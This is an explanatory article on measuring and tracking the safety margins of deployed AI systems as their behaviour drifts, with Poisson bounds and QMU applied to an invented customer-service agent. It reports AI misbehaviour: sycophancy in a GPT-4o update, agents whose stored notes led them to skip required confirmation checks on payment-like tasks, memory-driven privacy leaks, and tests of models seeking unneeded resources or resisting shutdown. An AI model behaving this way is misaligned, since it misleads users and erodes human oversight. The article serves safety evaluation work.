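# Estimating the Remaining Safety Margin of a Deployed AI System Whose Behaviour Drifts

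## What a safety margin is and how drift reduces it

The safety margin of a deployed AI system is the distance between how the system behaves now and the limit beyond which its behaviour is unacceptable. Engineers have long used such margins for bridges, bolts and aircraft. An AI system adds a difficulty because it keeps changing after release, as its developer updates the model, operators connect new tools, memory accumulates, and users change what they ask for. Drift is any change over time in how a deployed system behaves, whatever the cause. It can use up a margin that testers measured correctly at release.

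OpenAI has published an unusually full account of one such loss. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it rolled out an update to GPT‑4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the change to several adjustments that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal (a score that training pushes the model to raise) built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that the adjustments together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A shorter post from the same week, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the error to too much attention to short-term feedback.

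Before OpenAI released the ChatGPT update, offline evaluations, which run a model through fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluation and trial results and released the update. Users then complained about the model's tone, as The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model's behaviour fell short of its expectations. It changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation) that night, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

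Sycophancy changed, but no test in the launch process had measured it, so there was no baseline from release to compare later measurements with. The evaluations may well have been right about everything they covered. But a system has a separate margin for each kind of failure, and good results on one are only weak evidence about the others.

### Strength, load and limit

Suppose a steel beam breaks under a load of 40 kilonewtons and the floor above it applies 10. The safety margin is 30 kilonewtons, and the safety factor, strength divided by load, is 4. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin et al., 2024), a catalogue for people who draft AI standards, lists factors of 4 and above as typical for fasteners on critical structures. Where that much spare strength is impractical, engineers can compensate for a thin margin by inspecting more often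 and controlling the manufacturing process more tightly, or by assuming worst-case operating conditions.

For an AI system, the limit is the highest acceptable value of some measured quantity, such as harmful actions per 100,000 tasks. The limit corresponds to a beam's strength and the current failure rate corresponds to the load, so the safety factor is the limit divided by a cautious estimate of the current rate.

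The analogy with a beam is inexact in places. A beam's strength is set by its steel, but people choose the limit for an AI system, partly on moral grounds. Engineers in mature fields may be able to look up the limit in an approved standard, as Gipiškis and colleagues point out, but general-purpose AI has no such standard. A failure rate also depends on both the system and its tasks. The same model may do well on questions about late parcels and badly with people trying to trick it out of money.

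Gipiškis and colleagues themselves apply the term to AI differently. They define the margin as the distance between the current model and a plausible version with dangerous capabilities or system failures, and developers can track it with proxy tasks of graded difficulty. This distance is useful to know before releasing a more capable model, but measuring it would probably not have caught the problem with the GPT‑4o update, which was in the model's manner rather than its capabilities.

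A beam can lose its safety margin because it rusts or because someone puts a heavier machine on the floor. An AI system can likewise lose margin because its behaviour changes or because its use does. Suppose a customer-service agent answers queries and issues refunds for an online shop. Its margin shrinks if it starts to grant refunds against the shop's policy more often. The margin also shrinks if the agent's behaviour stays the same but the shop raises the largest refund it may issue from £50 to £5,000, because each mistake can now cost more and the shop should tolerate fewer of them. GPT‑4o lost margin in both ways. The model was growing more sycophantic while people were bringing it more serious questions. OpenAI wrote that users had begun to seek deeply personal advice from ChatGPT, something it had not seen as much even a year earlier. Flattery can do much more harm to someone deciding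 whether to leave a marriage than to someone who wants a recipe.

### Where drift comes from

The most obvious source of drift is a change to a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, while its name stays the same. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found in *Silent Updates* that the identifier "deepseek-chat", which customers use to access a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, covered ten releases in nineteen months. DeepSeek documented those releases publicly, but customers of other providers often have less information. Two of the nine providers in the study publish which dated version a general name currently points to, and none lets outsiders verify that the model answering them is the one in the published safety evaluation.

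In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) estimated how often served models change. Every hour for more than four months, they sent a one-letter prompt to endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve their models, and compared the probabilities returned for the first word-fragment of the answer. Across 189 endpoints they flagged 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. The rate was 2.2 at Fireworks and zero across nineteen OpenAI endpoints. No provider confirmed a particular change, though Nebius replied that it makes changes regularly. The researchers set a strict threshold, so they probably missed small shifts. A flagged change could also come from new hardware as easily as from new weights. The flagged changes are therefore occasions when a safety margin might have moved, and some may have been harmless.

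Customers also alter weights through fine-tuning, which is further training on their own examples. This can make a model less safe even when the examples are harmless. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that more attacks succeeded against two open models, Llama‑2 7B and Mistral 7B, after they were fine-tuned on ordinary datasets of mathematics problems, sentiment labels and code. According to the review in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning on insecure code can even make a model misbehave on unrelated questions, although some models are resistant and the resistance depends on the training topic. A shop that fine-tunes its customer-service agent on old support tickets should treat the developer's published safety results as results for a different model.

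A model's behaviour can also change while its weights stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults in the software that serves the company's Claude models. On 5 August 2025, a routing error began sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spread traffic across its servers made the error far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Some users had a larger share of their requests misrouted, because the system tended to keep sending a user's follow-up messages to the same wrong server.

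Two other bugs overlapped with the routing error. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The other made the software that picks each next word sometimes drop the most probable candidate. An earlier workaround had hidden this fault until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. Anthropic's evaluations missed the degradation users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. The bugs reduced the quality of answers, and the postmortem gives no evidence that harmful behaviour increased. But they show that a deployed system's behaviour can change even when its developer has not changed the model.

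Settings around the model matter in the same way. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that affected its coding agent in March and April 2026: a lower default amount of reasoning, a bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning in sessions that had once sat idle, and a new system-prompt line to shorten answers. The new line had passed weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one test. Customers who called the same models directly through Anthropic's programming interface were unaffected, so a margin measured there would have been wrong for the coding agent. System prompts can also change without authorization. Chauvin and colleagues recount three incidents in 2025 in which users of the chatbot Grok on the platform X received a modified system prompt. The operator blamed two of them on rogue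 employees.

Agents that keep notes between sessions can drift without an engineer changing anything. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) had agents do low-stakes coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user told it not to keep asking, and the agent wrote itself a note. The researchers then loaded the note into a fresh session with a simulated high-stakes task, such as a change to a payment, and counted how often the agent went ahead without the check that the task called for. Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 skipped the check in fewer than 1% of episodes. With notes and the same weights, the rate rose to between 66% and 81% for Sonnet and between 35% and 58% for Opus, depending on the set of tasks. In most of the notes, the agent had turned a remark about one chore into a standing rule. More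 careful note-taking would not remove the problem, since raw transcripts of the same harmless sessions also raised the rate, to between 10% and 60%. The researchers chose tasks that lay outside what the user had permitted, so these figures are not estimates for ordinary use.

Memory can also gradually reduce a safety margin. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) saved an office assistant's memory after different numbers of harmless interactions, then put the same probe questions to each saved state and to a version with no memory. Violations that they could trace to memory became more frequent as the memory grew. A typical failure is an assistant in a medical practice that mixes one patient's records into a reply to another patient. The highest rates come from questions that the researchers picked because they tended to cause violations, but a random sample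 showed the same upward trend at a lower level. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) found that biased memories degraded agents' tool use at rates of 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 for neutral memories. Memory, tools, accounts and users are part of a system's live state, which is everything beyond the weights that a running system has accumulated or has links to.

Finally, the people who send the system its inputs change. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an email agent through 1,867 messages from one mailbox at the energy company Enron. The messages date from January 2000 to August 2001, when the company was approaching collapse and the correspondence grew more sensitive. Violations accumulated whether or not the agent had memory, so memory could not be the whole explanation. (A cumulative count can only go up, so the plot is more useful as a warning against mistaking the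 cause than as a measurement.) Attackers also add to the load. Once a new jailbreak (a way of wording requests that gets round a model's refusals) circulates, an unchanged system will fail more often. Providers may then modify the model in response, which introduces a further change.

### Continual learning

In all these cases, weights change only when somebody trains and ships a new version. With continual learning, the model updates its own weights while it serves users. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant that learns this way. Some users who object to a refusal have a legitimate purpose, and the assistant learns that saying yes usually satisfies them. After thousands of such exchanges it refuses less, although nobody has attacked it or approved a new version. This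 drift is also harder to repair than drift caused by memory, where an operator can delete a bad note, because nobody knows how to reliably remove one harmful pattern from a model's weights.

According to the post, continual learning at scale had not arrived for frontier models, the most capable on the market, as of January 2026. The cases described above from later in 2026 are consistent with this, since they involve new releases, changed settings or stored notes, and none involves weights updated from live use. Outsiders cannot confirm whether any particular product learns this way, because providers let them verify so little.

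For agents with persistent memory, the results of Liang and colleagues are strong evidence against the post's claim that an evaluation of a model with fixed weights remains valid until the next update. A single note was enough to make the earlier measurement useless.

### Inspection, behavioural testing and stress testing

Inspection means examining a model's weights or its internal activations, the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer, instead of its outputs. It is like scanning a beam for cracks with ultrasound. Inspection could in principle reveal a weakness before it causes any failure. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative post expresses hope for tools that check whether the mechanisms behind refusal are intact after an update, but states that such tools do not yet exist.

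Behavioural testing means sampling a system's outputs under ordinary conditions and counting the failures. It is like watching the beam under everyday traffic, and it gives the failure rate needed to calculate the margin. It can detect only failures that appear in the sample and that testers thought to count, and OpenAI's tests of GPT‑4o fell short in this way.

Stress testing measures how much a system can withstand by making conditions steadily harder until it fails. With a language model, the tester might lengthen the conversation, make the user more insistent or allow an attacker more attempts. The result is the closest equivalent to a structure's breaking load, but it applies only to the kind of pressure the tester increased. An agent that withstands hours of hostile argument may still fail after reading a friendly remark in its own notes.

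### Why engineers break samples

If a beam has carried 10 kilonewtons for twenty years, we know it can carry that load, but not whether it would break at 11 or at 60. To find out, engineers load several beams from the same batch until each one breaks, and record the loads. This is a destructive test, one that breaks or permanently alters the specimen. Engineers use the results to estimate the strength of the unbroken beams, which works only if the broken and unbroken beams are alike. The spread of the results matters as much as their average, because a designer has to allow for the weakest beam in the batch.

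If engineers have only one beam and cannot replace it, they can still run a proof test, which applies a fixed load above normal use that they expect the beam to survive. A beam that survives 15 kilonewtons could bear at least that load on the day of the test. The test gives the engineers a minimum for the margin, but they do not learn how large the margin actually is, or whether the beam would sag visibly before breaking rather than snap without warning.

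A developer can copy an AI system's weights at almost no cost and run destructive tests on the copy as often as it likes, but the copy leaves out the system's live state, such as an agent's notes. Tests on only the weights of the Sonnet agent in *The Memory Trap* would have measured an unsafe-action rate below 1%, while the agent with its note skipped the necessary check in at least two out of three episodes.

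## Stating the margin as a number

Whether they test a copy or the running system, testers can turn their results into a margin in five steps: name the harm, choose a quantity that measures it, fix the limit, estimate the quantity's present value, and add the uncertainty in that estimate. The first three steps require most of the judgement, and the last two are largely arithmetic.

The example is again the online shop's customer-service agent. The agent and its figures are invented. An action counts as harmful if it pays out money against the shop's policy or shows one customer's details to another. Before release, the shop decides to tolerate at most 20 harmful actions per 100,000 tasks. Testers then run the agent on 200,000 tasks and find 8 harmful actions.

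### Choosing the harm, the quantity and the limit

A narrow definition of harm is easy to apply consistently, but it misses harms that nobody thought to include. Reviewers will disagree about individual cases under a broad definition, such as "bad service", so a change of reviewers could look like a change in the agent. The shop's definition is narrow, so a good result on it gives no information about rudeness or wrong delivery dates.

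Counting harmful actions per task is simple, but it gives a £5 refund the same weight as a £5,000 one. The shop could measure money lost instead. That captures severity, but a few large losses would dominate the total, and a test might easily contain none of them. The right unit depends on the harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) measures the economic damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks in US dollars.

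Testers should set the limit before they see any results, because afterwards it is tempting to put it just above whatever they found. A limit set early may turn out to be a bad one, and the shop must then change it openly and give its reasons.

Some industries have established numerical limits on risk. Murray and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's rule that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Developers of the most capable AI models seldom state limits of this kind. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that they mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of performance at which they must add particular safeguards. Murray and colleagues object that a capability is only the source of a risk. Knowing how well a model writes malicious software is not enough to predict how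 many attacks will follow or how much damage they will do.

Developers could close that gap by showing that their capability thresholds keep the remaining risk tolerable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve developers and found that none had shown this. Google DeepMind scored highest on this point, with 50%, and six developers scored 10% or less.

A limit can also be relative, such as "no worse than our human staff". This is attractive when nobody can defend an absolute figure, but the standard of comparison may change. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* describes a clause under which Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. Under such a limit, a system can regain its margin because another developer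 has become less careful.

### From a count to a margin

The agent's observed rate is 8 in 200,000, or 4 per 100,000. A second test of the same agent might well find 5 or 12 harmful actions, so the shop should not treat 4 per 100,000 as the true rate. It needs an upper bound, the highest rate still compatible with the data.

If harmful actions are rare, independent of one another and equally likely in every task, the number that turns up in a test follows a Poisson distribution. When the expected number is μ, the probability of finding exactly k is

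e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

To find the 95% upper bound, add up this expression for every k from 0 to 8 and raise μ until the sum falls to 0.05. That happens at μ = 14.4. In other words, if the true rate were high enough to produce 14.4 harmful actions in an average test of this size, testers would find 8 or fewer only one time in twenty. Dividing 14.4 by 200,000 gives an upper bound of 7.2 per 100,000. (A shortcut is to take half the 95th percentile of a chi-squared distribution with 18 degrees of freedom, which is twice the count plus two.)

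The bound accounts only for chance. If one badly worded refund template caused six of the eight failures, the test contains closer to three independent events than eight, so the real uncertainty is greater. The calculation also assumes that the reviewers caught every harmful action and that the test tasks resemble the real ones.

The safety factor is the limit divided by the upper bound, 20 / 7.2, or 2.8. The shop can also subtract the upper bound from the limit, which leaves a margin of 12.8 harmful actions per 100,000 tasks.

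Whether the difference or the ratio is more useful depends on the kind of drift the shop expects. If a new tool introduces a fault that causes 10 extra harmful actions per 100,000 tasks, the difference of 12.8 shows that the agent can absorb them, though with little to spare. The ratio is more useful if every kind of failure becomes twice as common because customers bring harder problems, since a safety factor of 2.8 can survive a doubling. The shop can also use ratios, but not differences, to compare harms measured in different units. But a ratio doesn't show scale. A limit of 2,000 with an upper bound of 720 also gives a safety factor of 2.8, even though an agent at that level harms a hundred times as many people.

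### Quantification of margins and uncertainties

American nuclear weapons designers have had to state margins for a system they cannot test in full. The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, but the directors of its three weapons laboratories must still report every year on whether the stockpile is safe and reliable. In 2001, the laboratories began to use a framework called quantification of margins and uncertainties, or QMU. At the request of Congress, the National Research Council independently evaluated the framework in *Evaluation of Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties Methodology* (2009).

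In QMU, the margin M is the distance between the best estimate of a component's performance, taken at the low end of its operating range, and the best estimate of the threshold it has to reach. The uncertainty U is the sum of the uncertainties in the performance and the threshold. The laboratories call M/U the confidence ratio. The committee's *Overview* illustrates the terms with a detonator that needs 100 volts to fire, give or take 5. Engineers design a firing system that supplies 150 volts, give or take 10, so M is 50 volts, U is 15 volts, and M/U is about 3.3. A ratio far above 1 should give high confidence that the detonator will work, and a ratio close to 1 needs careful examination.

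A weapon's performance has to stay above a threshold, but an AI system's failure rate has to stay below a limit, so the subtraction is reversed and M is the limit minus the observed rate. For the shop's agent, M is 20 − 4 = 16. U is the distance from the observed rate to the upper bound, 7.2 − 4 = 3.2, so M/U is about 5.

This treats the limit as exact, which is fair if the shop simply chose it. If the shop had instead estimated that its staff could put right 20 harmful actions per 100,000 tasks, give or take 4, then U would rise to 7.2 and M/U would fall to 2.2. (The committee warns that adding uncertainties together in this way may not be valid in more complicated systems.)

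M/U and the safety factor always agree on whether safety has been shown, because both exceed 1 exactly when the upper bound is below the limit. But the amount of testing affects them differently, as a comparison with a smaller test shows. Both tests are invented, with the same observed rate and a limit of 20. All figures except the two ratios are per 100,000 tasks.

| | 8 failures in 200,000 tasks | 2 failures in 50,000 tasks |
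|---|---|---|
| Observed rate | 4 | 4 |
| Upper bound | 7.2 | 12.6 |
| Limit minus upper bound | 12.8 | 7.4 |
| Safety factor | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| M | 16 | 16 |
| U | 3.2 | 8.6 |
| M/U | 5.0 | 1.9 |

If the true rate is 4, further testing would move the safety factor towards 5, which is the limit divided by that rate. M/U has no such ceiling, so the shop could raise it to 50 just by running more tests, without making the agent any safer. M/U is therefore better read as a measure of confidence that the agent is below the limit, while the safety factor is the better guide to how much worse the agent could get before reaching it.

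The committee judged QMU "a sound and valuable framework" but criticised parts of it, mostly in the chapter *Use of the QMU Methodology*. The laboratories treated U as covering essentially the whole range of possible values, but real distributions may have long tails, and it was hard to show that the stated range was wide enough. The estimates of U also relied heavily on expert judgement, and the committee expected that to continue. Designers use simulations for the parts of a weapon that only a nuclear explosion would exercise, and they check these simulations against records of past tests. But those tests were seldom done near the thresholds, where the predictions matter most.

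The laboratories defined U differently. In *Comparison and Contrast of the Use of QMU*, a comparison of their methods for the 2007 assessment, the committee found that Los Alamos set U at two standard deviations, while Livermore and Sandia used one. On the shop's data, one standard deviation is about 1.4 per 100,000, which gives an M/U of 11. Two standard deviations give 5.7, and the 95% bound gives 5. A reader who sees only "M/U = 11" cannot tell whether the ratio is high because the system is unusually safe or because the convention makes U small.

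Another distinction in the review also applies to AI. The committee imagines two designs of device. In the first, manufacturing varies, and 90% of the devices will work. In the second, the devices are all identical, and scientists are only 90% sure that they will work because they do not know some property of the material precisely. Using two devices at once raises the chance that at least one works to 99% with the first design, but leaves it at 90% with the second. Copies of an AI model are much closer to the second design. If the shop's testers left out a common type of request that the agent handles badly, every copy will handle it badly, and more tests drawn from the same set will not reveal it. The U of 3.2 includes only random uncertainty, so it does not account for such an omission.

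The committee thought M/U was most useful for showing change. For example, designers can calculate M/U for gas of different ages in a bottle inside a weapon, and use the results to decide when to replace the bottle. The weapons programme still uses margins this way. JASON (2026), a group of scientists that advises the US government, defines the lifetime of a weapon's plutonium core as the time until ageing causes an unacceptable loss of margin. Anyone tracking an AI system this way has to use the same definition of U each time, because a change in the definition would look like drift in the system.

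### One score or several

The committee was also concerned about failures that the laboratories had not identified. The laboratories' list of critical stages in a nuclear explosion, each with its own margin, was incomplete. Increasing one margin could also cause a different kind of failure. For example, a design change that made the weapon more certain to explode when intended might make it less safe in an accident. A team that watches a single number can easily miss this tradeoff.

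The shop has this problem on a small scale because it has put two harms into one count. The total would be 8 whether all eight were £5 refunds or leaked home addresses. Suppose there were four of each, and the shop would tolerate no more than 4 leaks per 100,000 tasks. Four leaks in 200,000 tasks give an upper bound of 4.6 per 100,000, so the safety factor for leaks is 0.87. The shop has not shown that the agent stays within the limit for leaks, even though the overall safety factor is a comfortable 2.8.

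Separate scores have looser bounds because each rests on fewer events. The bounds for leaks and refunds add up to 9.2, compared with 7.2 for the combined count. Using more bounds also makes it more likely that at least one is wrong. With independent 95% bounds for ten harms, the chance that at least one true rate lies above its bound can reach 40%. Testers can compensate by using stricter bounds, but then they need more data to show the same margin.

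An overall score is still useful for quickly comparing versions. The shop should not use it to decide whether to release the agent unless the harms it combines are about equally serious, or the shop has weighted them in advance.

### A score without its uncertainty

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers templates for writing one and illustrates statistical reasoning with a short example. In the example, an organisation has set a risk threshold of 0.25 for an AI system, and testing and field data give an estimated risk score of 0.18. Since the score is below the threshold, the organisation considers the system acceptable to deploy.

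The difference is 0.07 and the ratio is about 1.4, but the example gives no uncertainty, which both M/U and a safety factor require. It also does not state how many tests the score is based on, how the organisation combined test results with field data, or what a score of 0.18 measures. The number of tests alone could change whether the system passes. If the score were the share of tests that the system failed, 9 failures in 50 tests would give an upper bound of about 0.29, which is over the threshold. With 180 failures in 1,000 tests, the bound would be about 0.20, and the system would pass. (When failures are this common, the binomial distribution is the right one to use, rather than the Poisson.) If the score is a panel's judgement on a scale from 0 to 1, neither calculation applies, and the organisation would have to find out how much another panel's score might differ.

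The short example is only for teaching, and elsewhere in the paper Lee and colleagues ask for confidence intervals and a rule, declared in advance, for combining several measures. Their longer case study includes more of what the short example lacks. It concerns a government pilot in which an AI model replaces one of two human reviewers of tenders. On 200 synthetic tenders, the inconsistency rate was 2.8% for a human paired with the AI and 3.0% for two humans. The researchers conclude with 95% confidence that the rate for the human-AI pair is below their limit of 5%.

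That conclusion is not secure. If each of the 200 tenders counts as one trial, 2.8% is between five and six inconsistencies, and an exact upper bound would lie between 5.2% and 5.8%, above the limit. The reviewers may have scored several criteria per tender, which would provide more data. The researchers also used a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the results and can produce bounds that are too narrow when events are few. The AI's advantage of 0.2 percentage points over the human pair amounts to less than half a tender, far too little to show that the AI is as consistent as a person.

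### What the EU Code of Practice requires

Safety margins also appear in the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), part of a voluntary code that helps developers of general-purpose AI models comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter covers systemic risks, the large-scale risks that come with the most capable models. The Future of Life Institute hosts the full English text as *Safety & Security Chapter*.

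Under Measure 4.1, a developer that signs the code divides each of the main systemic risks into tiers. It has to define the tiers in terms of the model's capabilities, and may add other measures such as the model's propensities or estimates of risk. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. The developer then decides whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable, "incorporating a safety margin". The margin has to be appropriate to the risk and take account of three kinds of limitation, change and uncertainty:

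- in the sources of the risk, such as a model that becomes more capable after the assessment;
- in the assessment itself, such as tests that fail to draw out everything the model can do;
- in the safeguards, which people might get round or switch off.

Measure 4.1 sets no formula, unit or minimum for the safety margin. It does not require a number, although the law firm Gilbert + Tobin tells its readers that developers must "quantify the safety margin". A developer could apparently comply by explaining in words why it stopped one tier short of the dangerous one. Measure 7.2 does require the developer to give the EU's AI Office a report with details of the margin and the foreseeable conditions under which the developer's justification would no longer hold.

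The code's "safety margin" is an allowance for what the assessment may have missed, so it corresponds more closely to U than to M. The chapter applies to developers of models, not to businesses that build systems on them, so the shop has no duties under it. By the code's standard, though, the shop's U of 3.2 is badly incomplete, because it covers chance in the sample but not later changes to the agent, requests harder than those in the test, or customers who find a way round the safeguards. A table of the Poisson distribution doesn't give figures for these other uncertainties. The shop can estimate each one roughly and add it to U, or leave them out and require a safety factor well above 1. The advantage of rough estimates is that others can see and dispute them.

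### Harms without a defensible number

For some harms, any numerical limit looks indefensible. Few people would want to state publicly how often a chatbot should be allowed to encourage a suicidal person to end their life. For other harms, such as an AI system helping someone start an epidemic, there may be no past cases from which to estimate a rate.

A limit of zero on the failure rate would make the safety factor zero for every tested system, because the upper bound on the failure rate stays above zero however many tests an agent passes. An operator that adopted such a limit would have to withdraw the system or ignore the limit.

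A better reply is to use ordered categories. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes how two thresholds can divide risks into those that are unacceptable in any circumstances, those that are acceptable once specific safeguards are in place, and those that need nothing further. Murray and colleagues describe a finer scheme by Wisakanto and colleagues, in which assessors place harms in broad bands of severity and likelihood that span orders of magnitude. People who cannot agree on a figure such as 20 per 100,000 may well agree on a band.

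Proxy tasks are another substitute, along the lines Gipiškis and colleagues suggest. To assess whether a model could help make a pathogen, for example, testers can order laboratory questions by difficulty, from undergraduate to specialist level, and record the level at which the model begins to fail. The margin is the number of levels between that one and the level at which the model's help would be dangerous.

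Both substitutes lose information. Nobody can divide a margin of "two tiers below the limit" by an uncertainty, and drift within a band does not show. A failure rate could rise from 1 in 9,000 to 1 in 1,100 and stay in the band between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. Proxy tasks also depend on the link between the task and the harm, which Murray and colleagues find is the weakest part of capability thresholds.

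The objection is a good reason not to set precise rates for some harms, but the operator still needs to set a limit in advance. Deciding what belongs in a category also sets a limit and takes the same moral judgement. An operator that releases a system knowing it will sometimes fail has accepted some rate of failure, whether or not it writes the rate down. There is a real danger that staff will come to treat a written limit as an allowance to use up, but outsiders would find an unwritten one much harder to challenge. The shop also doesn't have to treat all harms alike. It could keep its numerical limit for mistaken refunds and put the disclosure of a customer's address to a violent former partner in a separate category, where a single case is enough to withdraw the agent.

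## Finding out whether the system has changed

In this invented example, the shop's testers sample another 100,000 of the agent's tasks three months after release and find 9 harmful actions. The release test found 8 in 200,000, so the observed rate has risen from 4 per 100,000 to 9. The testers want to know whether the agent has drifted and whether it still has its margin. These are separate questions, and the same data can be reassuring about one and worrying about the other.

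### Nine failures in 100,000 tasks

If the agent has not changed, each of the 17 harmful actions in the two tests had a one-in-three chance of falling in the later test, which covers a third of the tasks. The probability that 9 or more would fall there is about 0.075. This is the one-sided p-value, the chance that an unchanged agent would show a rise at least this large. By the usual convention, a p-value must be below 0.05 to count as evidence of a change, so drift is unproven. With a tenth harmful action in the later test, the p-value would have been 0.043.

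The safety margin has to be calculated separately from the test for drift. Nine failures in 100,000 tasks give an upper bound of 15.7 per 100,000. Dividing the limit of 20 by this bound gives a safety factor of 1.3, down from 2.8 at release. Part of the fall comes from the smaller test, because 4 failures in 100,000 tasks, the same rate as at release, would have given a factor of 2.2. The extra failures account for the rest. The shop can still show that the agent is within its limit, but only just, even though there has been no statistically significant drift.

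The drift test assumes the agent is unchanged unless the data show otherwise, while the safety factor assumes the failure rate is as high as the data allow. It is therefore easy to report "no significant drift" after a small test, but hard to show a safety margin. If the shop had checked only 1,000 tasks and found no failures, it would have no evidence of drift, but the upper bound on its failure rate would be 300 per 100,000 and its safety factor would be 0.07.

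The shop's tests are also too small to detect drift reliably. If the true rate had risen from 4 to 9, tests of these sizes would show a significant change only about four times in ten. The shop would have an 80% chance of detecting a change only if the rate reached about 13. To have the same chance of detecting a rise from 4 to 9, it would need to test roughly 300,000 tasks at release and another 300,000 later. A 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the new rate to the old one runs from 0.9 to 5.7, so the agent may be slightly safer than at release or more than five times as dangerous.

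More data can strengthen the evidence of drift while also raising the estimated safety factor. Suppose the next 100,000 tasks also contain 9 harmful actions. The later total is then 18 in 200,000, and the p-value falls to 0.038, so the shop would conclude that the agent has drifted. But the upper bound also falls, to 13.3, which raises the safety factor to 1.5.

### Asking the same questions again

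Samples of live tasks are a poor way to detect drift, because harmful actions are rare and a change in what customers ask for can look like a change in the agent. Testers can make a more precise comparison by fixing a set of questions at release and asking them again later, choosing questions on which the system fails often enough for a change to show. Because the questions stay the same, changes in customers' requests do not affect the comparison. However, the fixed set cannot detect problems with new kinds of request, so the shop still needs its live samples.

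The grader has to stay fixed as well. Operators often use a second language model to grade answers, and the provider of that model may change it without notice. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, proposes a check that uses "anchors", a fixed set of items that people have already scored. The current grader rescores some of them at regular intervals. Because the items and human scores stay the same, any move away from those scores must come from a change in the grader. When Li replaced one Gemini model with another as grader, the method detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the product. It was also correct in 110 of 120 runs in which a stricter grading prompt made the product look worse. For an occasional comparison, operators can more simply keep the release answers and grade them again alongside the new ones.

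The next step is a null test, which compares two samples from the unchanged system to see how much they differ by chance. The shop could split its release test into two halves of 100,000 tasks. If six of the eight harmful actions fell in one half and two in the other, the unchanged agent would seem to have started taking harmful actions three times as often. A split at least that uneven happens by chance 29% of the time.

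A null test shows that a measurement reads zero when the system hasn't changed. To find out whether the measurement also responds to real drift, testers can deliberately make copies of the system worse by known amounts and measure each one, as a laboratory checks a scale with known weights. Without this step, a reading of "no drift" could mean that the test questions are insensitive to drift.

Testers then compare the new and old answers to each question, which removes the variation caused by some questions being harder than others. If the score differences have a standard deviation s across n independent questions, the standard error of the average difference is s/√n. Paraphrases of one question are not independent, because a model that gets one wrong is likely to get the others wrong too.

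The standard error gives the minimum detectable drift, the smallest true change that the test would notice with a stated probability. For an 80% probability and a two-sided test at the 5% level, it is

minimum detectable drift = 2.8 × standard error

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. A measured change has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to count as significant. Measurements scatter around the true change, so the true change has to be 0.84 standard errors above that threshold for 80% of measurements to exceed it. Halving the minimum detectable drift takes four times as many questions.

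When a comparison finds no significant change, testers should also report how large a change it could have missed. They can do this with an equivalence bound, the smallest symmetric range around zero that contains the whole 90% confidence interval. If the interval runs from −9.2 to +0.3 percentage points, the result is not significant, but the equivalence bound is 9.2 points, so testers should not report it as "no change".

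### Kaplan's experiment with known drift

Jerry Kaplan of Stanford University carried out all of these steps on two small open models in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, a preprint from October 2026. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason in writing before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which answers directly. He fine-tuned several versions of each on the same 6,000 medical questions for the same amount of training, varying only the share of answers that were subtly harmful, from none to all.

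Kaplan then tested the models on matters other than medicine. One set of questions measured self-interest by testing whether the model declines resources or access that its task does not require. Another tested whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Both sets had 30 groups of questions, with six paraphrases in each. A third set contained 35 plainly harmful requests from a public benchmark. Another model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, labelled the answers. Drift was the change in the percentage of acceptable answers relative to the same model fine-tuned only on correct advice.

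In the null test, 40 versions answered every question twice. The two sets of self-interest answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, as expected by chance. When the grader scored 600 replies a second time, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. Most of the noise came from randomness in the models' answers, so adding questions would improve the measurement far more than improving the grader would.

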